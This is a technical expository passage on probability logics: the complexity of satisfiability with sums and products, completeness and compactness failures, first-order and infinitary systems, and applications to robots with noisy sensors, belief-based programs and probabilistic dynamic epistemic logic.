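If w(rain ∧ wind) = 1/2 and the probability of rain given wind equals the probability of wind, then w(rain ∧ wind)/w(wind) = w(wind), so w(wind)² = 1/2. Hence w(wind) = 1/√2, or about 0.707, which isn't a fraction of whole numbers. Every satisfiable formula that uses sums but not products of probabilities has a model in which all the probabilities are such fractions, so no formula of that kind is equivalent to these two conditions together.

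### Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's language with products

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had already extended their logic in this direction, mainly to reason about conditional probability. *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic* describes a basic formula of the larger language as a comparison of two polynomials in weights. We can again replace each weight with a sum of weights of atoms, but this now produces polynomial inequalities, so linear programming no longer applies. The methods for linear inequalities rely on solution sets with flat sides and with corners whose coordinates can be written as short fractions. Polynomial inequalities can have curved solution sets, and their only solution may be irrational.

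Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo replaced the axioms for linear inequalities with those of the theory of real closed fields. A real closed field is a number system in which exactly the same first-order statements about addition, multiplication and order are true as in the real numbers. Alfred Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. To obtain a complete system, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo also added the quantifiers "for every real number" and "there exists a real number" to the language.

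Ibeling and colleagues gave a complete system without these quantifiers. It adds seven axioms about multiplication to their system for sums. Most are familiar from school, such as a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c. A less familiar one is that if a ≥ b and c ≥ d, then

ac + bd ≥ ad + bc.

This expresses (a − b)(c − d) ≥ 0 in a language without subtraction.

Completeness for sums relied on the fact that we can refute an unsolvable system of linear inequalities by adding up multiples of its members. For polynomials, a theorem of Gilbert Stengle's from 1974, known as the Positivstellensatz, plays the same role. To refute an unsolvable system, we may also have to multiply inequalities together and use the fact that squares are never negative. For example, suppose someone claims that w(rain) · w(¬rain) > 1/4. Let x and y be the two weights, so x + y = 1. Then

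(x − y)² + (4xy − 1) = (x + y)² − 1 = 0.

The square is at least 0, and the claim makes the other bracket positive, so their sum can't be 0.

### The cost of products

As Bläser and colleagues recount, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved that satisfiability for the language with products is NP-hard and lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard closed the gap between these bounds in 2022 by showing that the problem is complete for the class ∃R. This class contains every problem that we can translate, in polynomial time, into whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE, but no one knows whether it differs from either. Other ∃R-complete problems include finding the fewest guards who can see every point of a polygonal art gallery, and deciding whether some weights bring a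 neural network's training error below a given threshold.

The NP procedure for linear formulas guesses a few worlds and their probabilities. If formulas can also multiply weights, a few worlds are still enough, because we can fix the value of every weight in the formula and shift probability among the atoms as before. But the probabilities may now be irrational, and even rational ones may be too long to write down in polynomial time. So the procedure guesses only the worlds and treats their probabilities as unknowns in a polynomial system. Deciding whether that system has a solution is an ∃R problem.

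Ibeling and colleagues proved that replacing general products with statements of independence, as some researchers have proposed, does not avoid this complexity, even if formulas can express only that two events are equally likely or that they are independent. They started from the problem of deciding whether a system of equations of the forms x + y = z and xy = 1 has a solution with every unknown between 1/2 and 2, which is already ∃R-complete. They represented each unknown x by an event with probability x/(2n), where n is the number of unknowns.

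- To express x + y = z, we take two events that can't occur together, equally likely as the events for x and y, and say that their union is as likely as the event for z.
- To express xy = 1, we say that the events for x and y are independent and that both occur with probability 1/(4n²).

We can express fixed probabilities such as 1/(4n²) by adding equally likely events. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when the equations have a solution.

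| Language | Satisfiability | Finite list of axioms |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons | NP-complete | impossible without a special rule such as polarization |
| sums | NP-complete | yes |
| comparisons of conditional probabilities | ∃R-complete | unknown |
| products | ∃R-complete | yes |

For comparisons of conditional probabilities, the usual reference is Zoltan Domotor's infinite list of axioms from 1969. Ibeling and colleagues found an apparent gap in Domotor's proof that some probability measure fits every ranking that obeys the axioms. The proof assigns numbers to pairs of worlds so as to respect the ranking, then treats each number as the product of the two worlds' probabilities, which it may not be. For two worlds with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the products are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. The numbers 1/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 5/12 give the same ranking, but no probabilities for the two worlds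 have these products. Ibeling and colleagues proved that the axioms are sufficient when there are only two worlds, and left the general case open.

The complexity classes in the table compare problems with one another and don't give running times. In particular, "NP-complete" doesn't mean "needs exponential time".

### Restrictions that make reasoning easier

A problem that is hard in general may be easy for the formulas that people write. Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) looked for such cases in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. Their formulas are lists of inequalities about variables that may take several values, and they found that satisfiability becomes manageable when the inequalities are linear and the variables interact in a tree-like way.

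Suppose there is a proposition "it rains on day i" for each of 100 days, and every weight in the list concerns a single day or two neighbouring days. A full probability distribution has 2^100 unknowns. Ganian and colleagues use only the probabilities of the four combinations for each pair of neighbouring days, which makes 99 × 4 = 396 unknowns. They also require overlapping pairs, such as (5, 6) and (6, 7), to give the same probability of rain on the day they share. The result is a small linear program. We can build a full distribution from any solution by drawing the weather for day 1 and then drawing each later day's weather from its conditional probability given the day before.

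The same method works when the pattern of variables that occur together is close to a tree. Treewidth is a standard measure of this closeness, and the chain of days has treewidth 1. For any fixed treewidth, the method takes polynomial time. If the number of values per variable is also bounded, the exponent of the formula's length in the running time does not grow with the treewidth.

The method works only if the formula is a plain list. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's language also has "or", so we can write "w(p) = 0 or w(p) = 1" for each proposition p. We can then turn a clause such as "p or q or not r" into "w(p) = 1 or w(q) = 1 or w(r) = 0", and testing the formula amounts to ordinary propositional satisfiability. The problem is therefore NP-complete even if no weight involves more than one proposition.

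Other restrictions on plain lists don't help enough. The problem stays NP-complete even if every variable has two values and occurs together with at most eight others. If instead there are few variables with many values, the problem is hard for the class W[1]. Researchers usually take this to mean that the exponent on the formula's length in the running time must grow with the number of variables, though this depends on the unproved assumption that W[1]-hard problems have no faster algorithms.

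Ganian and colleagues found that when the language allows products, the problem is ∃R-complete even for a single variable. The variable can be a die with n + 1 sides, where each side from 1 to n has probability at most 1/n and side 0 takes up the rest. These n probabilities can vary freely between 0 and 1/n, so after rescaling they can represent the n unknowns of any system in a suitable ∃R-complete family. The problem is also ∃R-complete if every variable has two values and no weight mentions two variables. The polynomial arithmetic therefore makes the problem hard even when the events are trivial.

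### Causes

The 2025 papers also cover formulas about interventions, such as "the probability that a person would catch the disease if we vaccinated them". This can differ from the probability of disease given vaccination, because people who get vaccinated may differ from those who don't. In the usual models, due to Judea Pearl and others, a function computes each variable from earlier variables and hidden random inputs, and an intervention on a variable replaces its function with a constant.

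With interventions, satisfiability is still NP-complete for formulas with sums and ∃R-complete for formulas with products. But the method for the chain of days fails. Ganian and colleagues proved that satisfiability of linear formulas about interventions is NP-complete even when the variables have two values and occur only in separate pairs. This is because a formula can leave open which variable in a pair may influence the other, and this choice can encode a truth value.

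They found an algorithm for small numbers of variables and values. It tries every causal order and, for each, solves a linear program with one unknown for every possible combination of functions. Three two-valued variables require 6 programs with 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 unknowns each. With five two-valued variables, each program has 2^31 unknowns, more than two billion.

Bläser and colleagues showed that, in languages with a summation sign, adding a causal graph to the input can only make the problem harder. The graph shows which variables directly influence which. A graph in which every earlier variable may influence every later one imposes no restriction, so the problem with a given graph includes the problem without one. With a graph in the input, the problem is ∃R-hard even for formulas that only compare single probabilities, because a graph can require variables to be independent, and the probabilities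 of independent variables multiply.

### Beyond products

Polynomials can't express some useful quantities, such as the entropy of a distribution, which contains logarithms. Nilsson used entropy to choose among the distributions that fit his premises. To reason about it, we could add the exponential function to the language with products. Ibeling and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody knew whether the resulting logic is decidable. A proof that it is would also settle a question, open since the 1940s, that Tarski raised about the real numbers with exponentiation.

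## Why some of these logics have no complete proof system

The axiom systems for sums and products of weights prove every valid formula. They don't prove every consequence of an infinite list of premises, and no sound system with finite proofs could. For example, the premises w(p) ≥ 1/2 − 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on together imply w(p) ≥ 1/2, because every number below 1/2 is also below some 1/2 − 1/n. But a proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can use only finitely many of these premises. If the highest bound among them is 1/2 − 1/1000, they are all true in a model where w(p) = 0.499, but the conclusion is false there, so a sound system can't contain such a proof.

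A logic is compact if a set of formulas has a model whenever every finite subset has one. The set containing the premises above and w(p) < 1/2 has no model, but each of its finite subsets does. The logic of weights is therefore not compact, and no system with finite proofs can be strongly complete for it. The ordinary completeness theorem still holds because it is about one formula at a time. It also covers any finite list of premises, since we can join them into one formula with "and".

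Tomović and colleagues point out that common knowledge causes the same failure even without probabilities. The infinite set containing Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on, together with "φ is not common knowledge", has no model, but every finite subset has one. An example is a situation where a few messengers have reached the generals and the next has not.

Both examples depend on a limit that finite proofs can't reach, but strong completeness for the language of thresholds fails even if we consider only sets that already contain their limits. The thesis *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* shows that some consistent sets have no model even though they contain "φ has probability at least r" whenever they contain the same claim for every smaller threshold. Strong completeness fails even if the language has only finitely many thresholds.

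For single formulas, limits cause no problem. Suppose rain and wind each have weight 2/3, and we have proved that "rain and wind" has weight at least 1/3 − 1/1000. The lowest weight it can have is a corner value of a linear program, and every corner value of this program is a multiple of 1/3, so the lowest weight is at least 1/3. The thesis proves that any two formulas γ and φ have such a margin, which depends only on how they are written. If γ implies that φ has probability at least r minus the margin, it also implies that φ has probability at least r. A rule with one premise can therefore replace a rule with infinitely many.

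A modeller with finitely many premises thus loses nothing in the propositional logic. In the first-order logics, even ordinary completeness fails.

### How far beyond arithmetic

If a logic has a complete system with finite proofs, a computer can list all its valid formulas. It generates every finite string of symbols, checks which strings are proofs, and prints the last line of each proof. Ordinary first-order logic has such a list, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is on it. If no program can list a logic's valid formulas, then the logic has no such complete system.

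*Decidability and expressiveness for first-order logics of probability* (Abadi and Halpern, 1994) shows that neither of Halpern's two first-order logics of probability has a complete proof system, even when the vocabulary is very small.

| Probability on | Vocabulary or domain | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| objects | one two-place predicate | Π²₁-complete |
| worlds | one one-place predicate | Π²₁-complete |
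| objects | one-place predicates only, no equality sign | decidable |
| objects or worlds | at most N objects, for a fixed N | decidable |

The definition of Π²₁ builds on arithmetic, whose statements are about whole numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Gödel proved that no system with finite proofs proves all the true ones and no false ones. A Π¹₁ statement puts "for every set of whole numbers" in front of an arithmetic statement. Second-order arithmetic allows quantifiers over sets of numbers anywhere in a statement. Its statements can therefore be about real numbers too, because an infinite sequence of binary digits can represent either a real number or a set of whole numbers. A Π²₁ statement begins with "for every collection of sets of whole numbers", and any statement of second-order arithmetic may follow.

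Validity is Π²₁-complete if a program can translate every Π²₁ statement into a formula that is valid exactly when the statement is true, and a program can also translate every formula into a Π²₁ statement that is true exactly when the formula is valid. The continuum hypothesis says that every infinite set of real numbers is as large as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers, and its negation is equivalent to a Π²₁ statement. Some sentence about probabilities, with a single one-place predicate, is therefore valid exactly when the continuum hypothesis is false. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, so they don't determine whether that sentence is valid.

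The decidable cases are those where a finite number of unknowns describes everything a formula can mention. With k one-place predicates, there are at most 2^k kinds of object. If the probability is on the objects, a formula's truth depends only on which kinds exist and how probable each kind is, so we can translate it into a statement about 2^k real numbers and apply Tarski's algorithm. This argument fails with equality, because w_y(y = x) is the probability of the single object x, so a formula can distinguish objects of the same kind. Halpern and Abadi found that validity is then at least as hard as second-order arithmetic, even if equality is the only symbol in the vocabulary.

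If the domain has three objects and the language has one one-place predicate, there are 2³ = 8 kinds of world. "For every object" becomes a conjunction of three formulas, and the probabilities of the eight kinds of world are the only unknowns. The bound on the domain's size must be fixed beforehand. If we allow all finite domains, no algorithm can list even the formulas of ordinary first-order logic that are valid in all of them, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

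### A grid of events

Halpern and Abadi's proofs relied on polynomials in probabilities, but Speranski and Grefenshtein showed that reasoning is no easier in a language with less arithmetic. Their formulas contain only two kinds of comparison, w(φ) = w(ψ) and w(φ) ≤ r, where r is a variable for a real number. They contain no addition or multiplication, and no weights or quantifiers inside weights.

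In the logic with probability on worlds, a single predicate U associates an event with each object x, namely the set of worlds where U(x) is true. "For every object" can therefore stand for "for every event", as long as the structure has enough objects. Speranski and Grefenshtein write a formula that forces half of the probability to fall on an infinite grid of non-overlapping events, in which the cell in row i and column j has probability 1/(2^(i+1) · 3^(j+1)):

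| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 1/54 | 1/4 |
| Row 1 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/108 | 1/8 |
| Row 2 | 1/24 | 1/72 | 1/216 | 1/16 |

The other half of the probability is a stock of spare events for making comparisons. The grid then represents arithmetic as follows:

1. Row n represents the number n. The next number is the row that is half as likely.
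2. To express "y is half as likely as x" without addition, we say that there are two non-overlapping events, each exactly as likely as y, whose union is exactly as likely as x.
3. A set of pairs of numbers is an event made up of cells. The pair (2, 5) belongs to it if the event has a positive probability of occurring together with row 2 and column 5.
4. The event made up of the diagonal cells matches each row with the column of the same number.

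The logic still lacks addition and multiplication of whole numbers, but one set of pairs can encode both, and a formula that uses only "the next number" can check whether a given set does so. This is enough to translate every Π¹₁ statement.

We can then use variables for real numbers to quantify over sets of natural numbers. The set {0, 2} corresponds to 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, the sum of the probabilities of rows 0 and 2. To recover the set from 5/16, we go through the rows in order and keep each row whose probability doesn't push the total above 5/16. We keep row 0 because 1/4 ≤ 5/16, skip row 1 because 1/4 + 1/8 > 5/16, and keep row 2 because 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Being able to quantify over sets in this way makes validity at least as hard as second-order arithmetic.

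Speranski and Grefenshtein represent a collection of sets by the probabilities of events that don't overlap the grid. A real number belongs to the collection if it is the probability of some object's event outside the grid. Different structures contain different events, so a formula that is true in all structures is true for every such collection. Validity is therefore Π²₁-hard even in this small language.

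The same construction works when the probability is on objects. That logic needs a two-place predicate R to associate each object x with the set of objects y for which R(x, y) is true.

In the propositional logics, adding products raised the complexity from NP to ∃R, but here the arithmetic makes no difference. Speranski and Grefenshtein proved that without quantifiers over real numbers, validity is Π¹₁-complete in both logics, even with addition and multiplication. Every sentence without these quantifiers that has a model also has a countable one, and we can encode a countable model as a set of whole numbers. A sentence is therefore valid exactly when it is true in every model encoded by such a set, which is a Π¹₁ statement. Quantifiers over real numbers do make a difference, because with them a sentence can require an uncountable domain, as in "for every r between 0 and 1, there is an object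 x with w(U(x)) = r".

Even Π¹₁ is a higher level of complexity than any in first-order arithmetic, so removing the real variables still doesn't allow a complete system with finite proofs. Researchers have instead accepted incomplete axioms, changed the number system, allowed infinite proofs, or restricted the language.

### Incomplete axioms

Halpern kept the real numbers and gave sound but incomplete axioms for both logics. The axioms combine first-order logic, the laws of real closed fields and the laws of probability. For domains with at most N objects, adding an axiom that states this limit makes them complete.

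Halpern compared the situation with Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians can't prove every truth about the numbers from these axioms, but they can derive most of ordinary number theory. Similarly, axioms for probability may be enough for the conclusions people want, even if some valid formulas have no proof.

This is a good defence of using the axioms, but the unprovable formulas aren't all exotic. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic*, found a simple one for probability on worlds:

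if w(∃x φ(x)) > 0, then ∃x(w(φ(x)) > 0).

For example, if there is a positive probability that some ticket wins a lottery, then some particular ticket has a positive probability of winning. This is valid because the distribution is discrete, so some single world with positive probability has a winning ticket, and that ticket's chance is at least the probability of that world. But if we drop the bound on the number of objects, the remaining axioms don't prove it. They require probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, so they allow a lottery with infinitely many tickets in which each ticket has probability 0 and some ticket is certain to win. We can add the formula as a new axiom, but by Halpern and Abadi's theorem some valid formulas will remain unprovable whatever axioms we add.

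### Probabilities that are not real numbers

*Lp* is a logic from the late 1980s with probabilities on objects. Bacchus (2013) allowed these probabilities to be elements of any totally ordered field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and an order that obey the usual laws. The real numbers and the fractions are both totally ordered fields. Others also contain infinitesimals, like the ε that Heifetz and Mongin used against Aumann's axioms.

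If probabilities can differ by infinitesimals, the premises w(p) ≥ 1/2 − 1/n, for every n, and w(p) < 1/2 have a model together, in which w(p) is 1/2 − ε for an infinitesimal ε. This example therefore no longer violates compactness, and Bacchus proved strong completeness for domains of bounded size. His axioms are those of first-order logic and ordered fields, simple laws of probability, and an axiom that limits the number of objects. He kept to finite domains to avoid the question of whether probabilities must add up over infinite sequences of events.

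In such fields, the grid of events also no longer describes exactly the whole numbers. With real numbers, repeatedly halving a row's probability gives numbers that approach 0, so every row is numbered by a whole number. A field with infinitesimals may allow extra rows with infinitesimal probability, which come after all the rows numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and formulas can't exclude them. Speranski and Grefenshtein note that their hardness results still hold under many changes to the definition of a model, provided the probabilities remain real numbers.

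Everything that Bacchus's axioms prove is true of real probabilities, since the real numbers are an ordered field. But some conclusions that hold for the real numbers no longer follow. For example, w(p) ≥ 1/2 doesn't follow from the infinite list of premises, and neither does "some number multiplied by itself gives 2", which is false in the field of rational numbers. Bacchus's example about heights has a similar limitation. To say that men's heights are normally distributed with mean 177 cm and standard deviation 13 cm, the logic has to use fractions that approximate the values of the normal distribution, because the field may not contain the exact ones.

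This matters little in everyday statistics, since nobody measures a proportion precisely enough to distinguish 1/2 from 1/2 − ε. It matters more when a formula expresses a limit, such as the claim that a repeated test eventually finds an error with probability 1.

### Infinite proofs

Another approach keeps the real numbers and gives up finite proofs. The central rule is the Archimedean rule:

from w_i(φ) ≥ r − 1/m for every whole number m ≥ 1/r, infer w_i(φ) ≥ r.

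The rule proves w(p) ≥ 1/2 from infinitely many premises in one step, so a proof that uses it is an infinite list of formulas, although each formula is finite.

Zoran Ognjanović and several colleagues developed systems with such rules for many probability logics. Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder applied the method to a first-order version of Fagin and Halpern's logic of knowledge and probability and proved strong completeness. Like Aumann's, their language has thresholds instead of sums of weights. They also use an infinite rule for common knowledge, which infers Cφ from Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on. A similar rule infers Eφ, "everyone in the group knows φ", from "agent i knows φ" for each i in the group, which allows infinitely many agents.

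These rules must also work inside other formulas. If we can prove, for every m, that θ implies that agent j knows that w_i(φ) ≥ r − 1/m, we should be able to conclude that θ implies that j knows that w_i(φ) ≥ r. Tomović and colleagues therefore state each infinite rule for formulas nested to any depth under "if … then", knowledge and certainty. This form of the rules lets them prove two results that their completeness proof needs. First, if ψ follows from some premises together with φ, then "φ implies ψ" follows from the premises alone. Second, if ψ follows from some premises, then "i knows ψ" follows from the statements that i knows each premise.

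Their language has no quantifiers over real numbers, and for a good reason. A formula has an infinite proof exactly when it belongs to every set of formulas that contains the axioms and is closed under the rules. If we number the formulas, this condition has the form "for every set of numbers, …". The set of formulas with such proofs is therefore at most Π¹₁, as Speranski and Grefenshtein point out. This matches the complexity of the logics without real variables but is too low for second-order arithmetic, so infinite rules can't give a complete system for Halpern's full languages.

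Speranski's (2026) paper on closure ordinals measured how long proofs that use the Archimedean rule have to be. We can collect theorems in stages, each adding whatever follows from earlier stages by one use of a rule. With finite rules, every theorem appears after finitely many stages. With the Archimedean rule, the premises may appear at stages 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the conclusion can appear only after all the finite stages, and further stages follow that one. Speranski proved that for many of these systems the process continues through every infinite ordering of stages that a computer program could describe, which is the longest possible.

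Nobody can write out an infinite proof or have a computer check it line by line. To use the Archimedean rule, we have to show by ordinary mathematics that all its premises hold, typically with one argument that covers every m. The completeness theorems for these systems therefore describe what follows from a set of premises but don't provide a method for finding it. Grefenshtein's *Infinitary calculus for first-order logic of probability with distribution on the domain* (2025) added a system of this kind for probabilities on objects.

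### Smaller languages

The remaining approach keeps both real probabilities and finite proofs but restricts what the formulas can express. Limiting the vocabulary helps only when the probability is on objects, because a single one-place predicate already makes probability on worlds intractable. Jung and colleagues tried other restrictions for probability on worlds, and several natural ones failed:

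- Formulas may have only two variables for objects, and none for real numbers. Validity is still Π¹₁-hard.
- Each comparison of weights may mention only one variable for an object, but variables for real numbers remain. A formula can then carry a probability from one object to another, as in "if w(A(x)) = r, then some y has w(A(y)) = r/2", and no program can list the valid formulas.
- Each comparison may mention only one variable of any kind, but the language has an equality sign. The formulas can then force the domain to be finite.

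With equality, formulas can require the domain to be finite, as in a lottery. Suppose that at most one object wins in any world, that the object named c has a positive chance of winning, and that every object's chance is at least as high as c's. If c's chance is 1/10, there can be at most ten objects. The formulas don't fix c's chance, so they allow every finite domain but no infinite one. A first-order sentence is then valid in all finite domains exactly when these conditions imply it, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no program can list the sentences valid in all finite domains.

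The language has a complete system with finite proofs for domains of any size if it excludes equality and allows at most one variable in each comparison of weights. Jung and colleagues call this restricted language the monodic fragment. Their axioms are Halpern's, with the lottery principle replacing the limit on the number of objects and the laws of ordered fields replacing those of real closed fields. The laws of ordered fields suffice because the fragment has no real variables. Every satisfiable sentence in the fragment has a model with finitely many worlds. If the first-order part is also decidable, for example because all predicates are one-place, the whole fragment is decidable.

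With only one free variable allowed, a formula can't relate the probabilities of two objects. It can express that a person has probability at least 0.9 of being married to somebody, since "somebody" leaves only one free variable. It can't express that two people who arrive at a party together wearing rings are probably married to each other, or that children are more likely than their parents to use a smartphone.

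Speranski's *On the decision problem for quantified probability logics* (2025) restricts the order of the quantifiers instead. The language is Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's logic with products, plus quantifiers over events. An algorithm can decide the validity of sentences in which every "for all events" comes before every "there exists an event". No algorithm can do this for sentences with the opposite order, even if we consider only finite probability spaces. Speranski obtained similar results for two logics based on Halpern and Abadi's.

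## Use in reasoning systems

These logics can still be useful to engineers despite the limits on their proof systems, because a robot can have the beliefs that a logic prescribes without proving theorems in it. A designer can use a logic to specify what a system should believe, to check that a program produces those beliefs, or to compute answers while the system runs. Specification is the most developed of these uses. Checking works for limited questions, and few systems compute with the axioms themselves.

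### A robot with unreliable sensors

Fagin and Halpern's logic of knowledge and probability does not represent actions. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque 2018, first published in 1999) adds them using the situation calculus, a first-order language for describing change. Each possible world is then a history, consisting of a starting state and the sequence of actions since.

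A designer who describes an action has to specify what it leaves alone as well as what it changes. Picking up a cup doesn't change its colour, and neither does opening a door. There are too many such facts to list, so Bacchus and colleagues adopted Raymond Reiter's solution of writing one axiom for each property, covering every action that can change it. For example, an object is broken after an action if it was fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it.

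Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque treat a noisy action as a hidden choice among exact ones. When a robot tries to move 1 unit, it may in fact move 0, 1 or 2 units. It can't tell which of these actions happened, but each has a likelihood. Each possible history of actions has a weight. When an action extends a history, the new history's weight is the old weight times the action's likelihood, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

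Suppose a robot on a line thinks it is probably at position 10. Its sensor shows the correct position with probability 1/2, and a number one too high or one too low with probability 1/4 each. The sensor reads 11 three times. The robot then tries to move forward 1 unit, and it moves 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Position | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
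| at the start | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| after reading 11 | 0 | 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| after reading 11 again | 0 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| after a third 11 | 0 | 0 | 4/13 | 8/13 | 1/13 | 0 | 0 |
| after trying to move 1 unit | 0 | 0 | 4/52 | 16/52 | 21/52 | 10/52 | 1/52 |

After one reading, the products for positions 10, 11 and 12 are 1/2 × 1/4, 1/8 × 1/2 and 1/8 × 1/4, which are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Position 10 is still the most likely because its prior probability was 1/2. After two more identical readings, the probabilities are 4/13, 8/13 and 1/13. Moving then spreads the probability out again. The robot can now be at 12 if it was at 10 and moved 2 units, was at 11 and moved 1, or was at 12 and didn't move, so the probability that it is at 12 is 4/13 × 1/4 + 8/13 × 1/2 + 1/13 × 1/4 = 21/52.

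If the errors and the initial beliefs follow normal distributions, the same two calculations give the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a position from noisy measurements. The logic also covers less regular cases, such as a sensor that can detect a book only when the light is on. Suppose the robot starts with four equally likely worlds, with the light on or off and a book there or not. If the sensor detects a book, the light must be on. But if the robot conditions only on there being a book, it assigns probability 1/2 to the light being on. It has to condition on having detected the book, just as prisoner a had to condition on the guard's answer, not only on the fact that b would die.

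The robot can also be certain of something without knowing it. If it knows only that the sensor is never off by more than 2, and the sensor reads 11, it knows that it isn't at 8. Position 9 also has weight 0, because errors of 2 have likelihood 0, so the robot is certain that it isn't at 9 but doesn't know it.

### When this is all the agent knows

A list of what a robot knows doesn't determine what it doesn't know. If we specify that it knows room 1 or room 2 contains a package, we can't conclude that it doesn't know which, since a robot that knows room 1 contains one also knows that at least one of the two rooms does. In 1990 Levesque introduced an operator O for "this is all that the agent knows". *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains* (Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2016) extends it to degrees of belief.

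A set of probability distributions over worlds represents an agent. She believes φ with weight r if every distribution in the set gives φ weight r, and she knows φ if they all give it weight 1. The formula O(φ: r) is true if the set contains exactly the distributions that give φ weight r. Leaving one out would give her information that isn't in her knowledge base.

Suppose all the robot knows is that room 1 or room 2 contains a package. It follows that it doesn't know which room contains one, or that room 1 is empty. A robot that can draw this conclusion has a reason to go and look. It doesn't follow that "room 1 contains a package" has positive weight, because some of the distributions put all their weight on worlds where only room 2 contains one. The random-worlds method would give the statement a degree of belief of 2/3. If the robot also believes with weight 0.6 that room 1 contains a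 package, and believes nothing else, then "only room 2 contains a package" has weight 0.4.

(One of their theorems needs a small repair. It states that whoever gives "every room is clean" weight r gives "room 1 is clean" weight at least r. This is true if "at least r" applies to each distribution separately. Their definition requires all the distributions to agree on one exact weight, and then the theorem fails, because one distribution may give "room 1 is clean" weight r while another gives it weight 1.)

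### Programs that test their own beliefs

A belief-based program has tests that refer to degrees of belief. Liu and Lakemeyer's *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (2025) gives the example of a robot on a line looking for coffee, which is at position 2. As long as its degree of belief that it is at position 2 is below 1, the robot may either try to move 1 unit east or sense whether there is coffee where it stands. A move takes it 1 or 2 units, with probability 1/2 each, and the sensor is accurate.

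The robot starts out certain that it is at 0. If it moves and then senses, it gives equal weight to positions 1 and 2 after moving, and a positive signal raises the weight for 2 to 1. If it really started at 0, it gets a positive signal with probability 1/2. A designer might want to know whether the robot has at least a 1/2 probability of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee, whichever permitted actions it chooses. The robot doesn't meet this requirement, because it may sense first. It may even keep sensing at 0 forever, so it may never find the coffee.

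The designer asks about both the robot's degree of belief and the probability of the runs in which that belief reaches 1. Liu and Lakemeyer allow the robot to be wrong about where it starts. If it starts at −1, a move takes it to 0 or 1, the sensor finds no coffee, and the robot becomes certain that it is at 1, which is wrong half the time.

This can't happen if the program assigns the correct probabilities to the possible starting states. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) proves this for another language with explicit belief states. Among all runs that end with the same degrees of belief, each state occurs exactly as often as those degrees imply. For example, if those runs end with weight 0.7 for "the robot is at 2", the robot is there in 70 per cent of them.

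Liu and Lakemeyer proved that no algorithm can check every property of every belief-based program. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, finite-state machines that change state at random whenever they read a letter. No algorithm can determine, for every automaton, whether some input brings it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. A belief-based program can simulate the automaton by treating each letter as an action, so that its degrees of belief match the probabilities of the automaton's states. Checking stays undecidable even if only the effects of actions or only their likelihoods can depend on the situation. Liu and Lakemeyer left open the case where neither can.

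An algorithm can verify properties with a fixed number of steps, such as finding the coffee within two steps. Only finitely many sequences of actions matter for these properties, and the possible starting points fall into finitely many types. In the coffee example, the types are 0, −1 and everything further west. Each type gives a finite model that existing model checkers, such as Prism and Storm, can examine. Liu, Huang and colleagues had earlier proposed a verification algorithm in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*.

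### Events that change what agents know

The coffee robot acts alone, but when there are several agents, an event can also change what they know about one another. Dynamic epistemic logic describes such changes with formulas like [!A]φ, which means that φ is true after someone truthfully and publicly announces A. As van Benthem (2009) puts it, learning A eliminates the worlds where A is false. *Conditional Probability and Update Logic* (van Benthem 2003) combined such updates with probability, as did Barteld Kooi in the same year. Each agent rescales the weights of the remaining worlds, which amounts to conditioning on A.

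There is a complication when A is itself about what someone believes. Suppose Ann gives rain weight 0.6 and someone announces "it is raining, and Ann isn't certain of it". This is true when the speaker announces it, but afterwards Ann is certain of rain, so it is false and she gives it weight 0. Yet the conditional probability of any statement given itself is 1. The axiom for announcements therefore refers to what will be true afterwards. If w_i(A) > 0, then

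[!A](w_i(φ) ≥ r) if and only if A implies w_i(A ∧ [!A]φ) ≥ r · w_i(A).

With axioms like this one, we can rewrite a formula about announcements as one without them, and then use the axioms we already have. The right side of this axiom compares two unknown weights, so the rewriting works in Fagin and Halpern's language of sums but not in Heifetz and Mongin's language of thresholds.

Most events are less public than an announcement. In *Dynamic update with probabilities* (2009), van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy and Kooi gave a general rule for updating probabilities after an event. The rule multiplies the prior weight of a world by the probability that the event occurs in that world and the probability that this event is the one the agent observed.

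For example, Ann and Bob both give rain probability 0.6. A forecaster telephones them and says either "wet" or "dry". She says "wet" with probability 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. Bob hears her clearly. Ann has a bad line, and from the sound alone she would give "wet" probability 0.8 and "dry" 0.2.

| World after the call | Prior | Chance of the word | Ann's hearing | Product | Ann's new weight |
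|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, "wet" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.755 |
| rain, "dry" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
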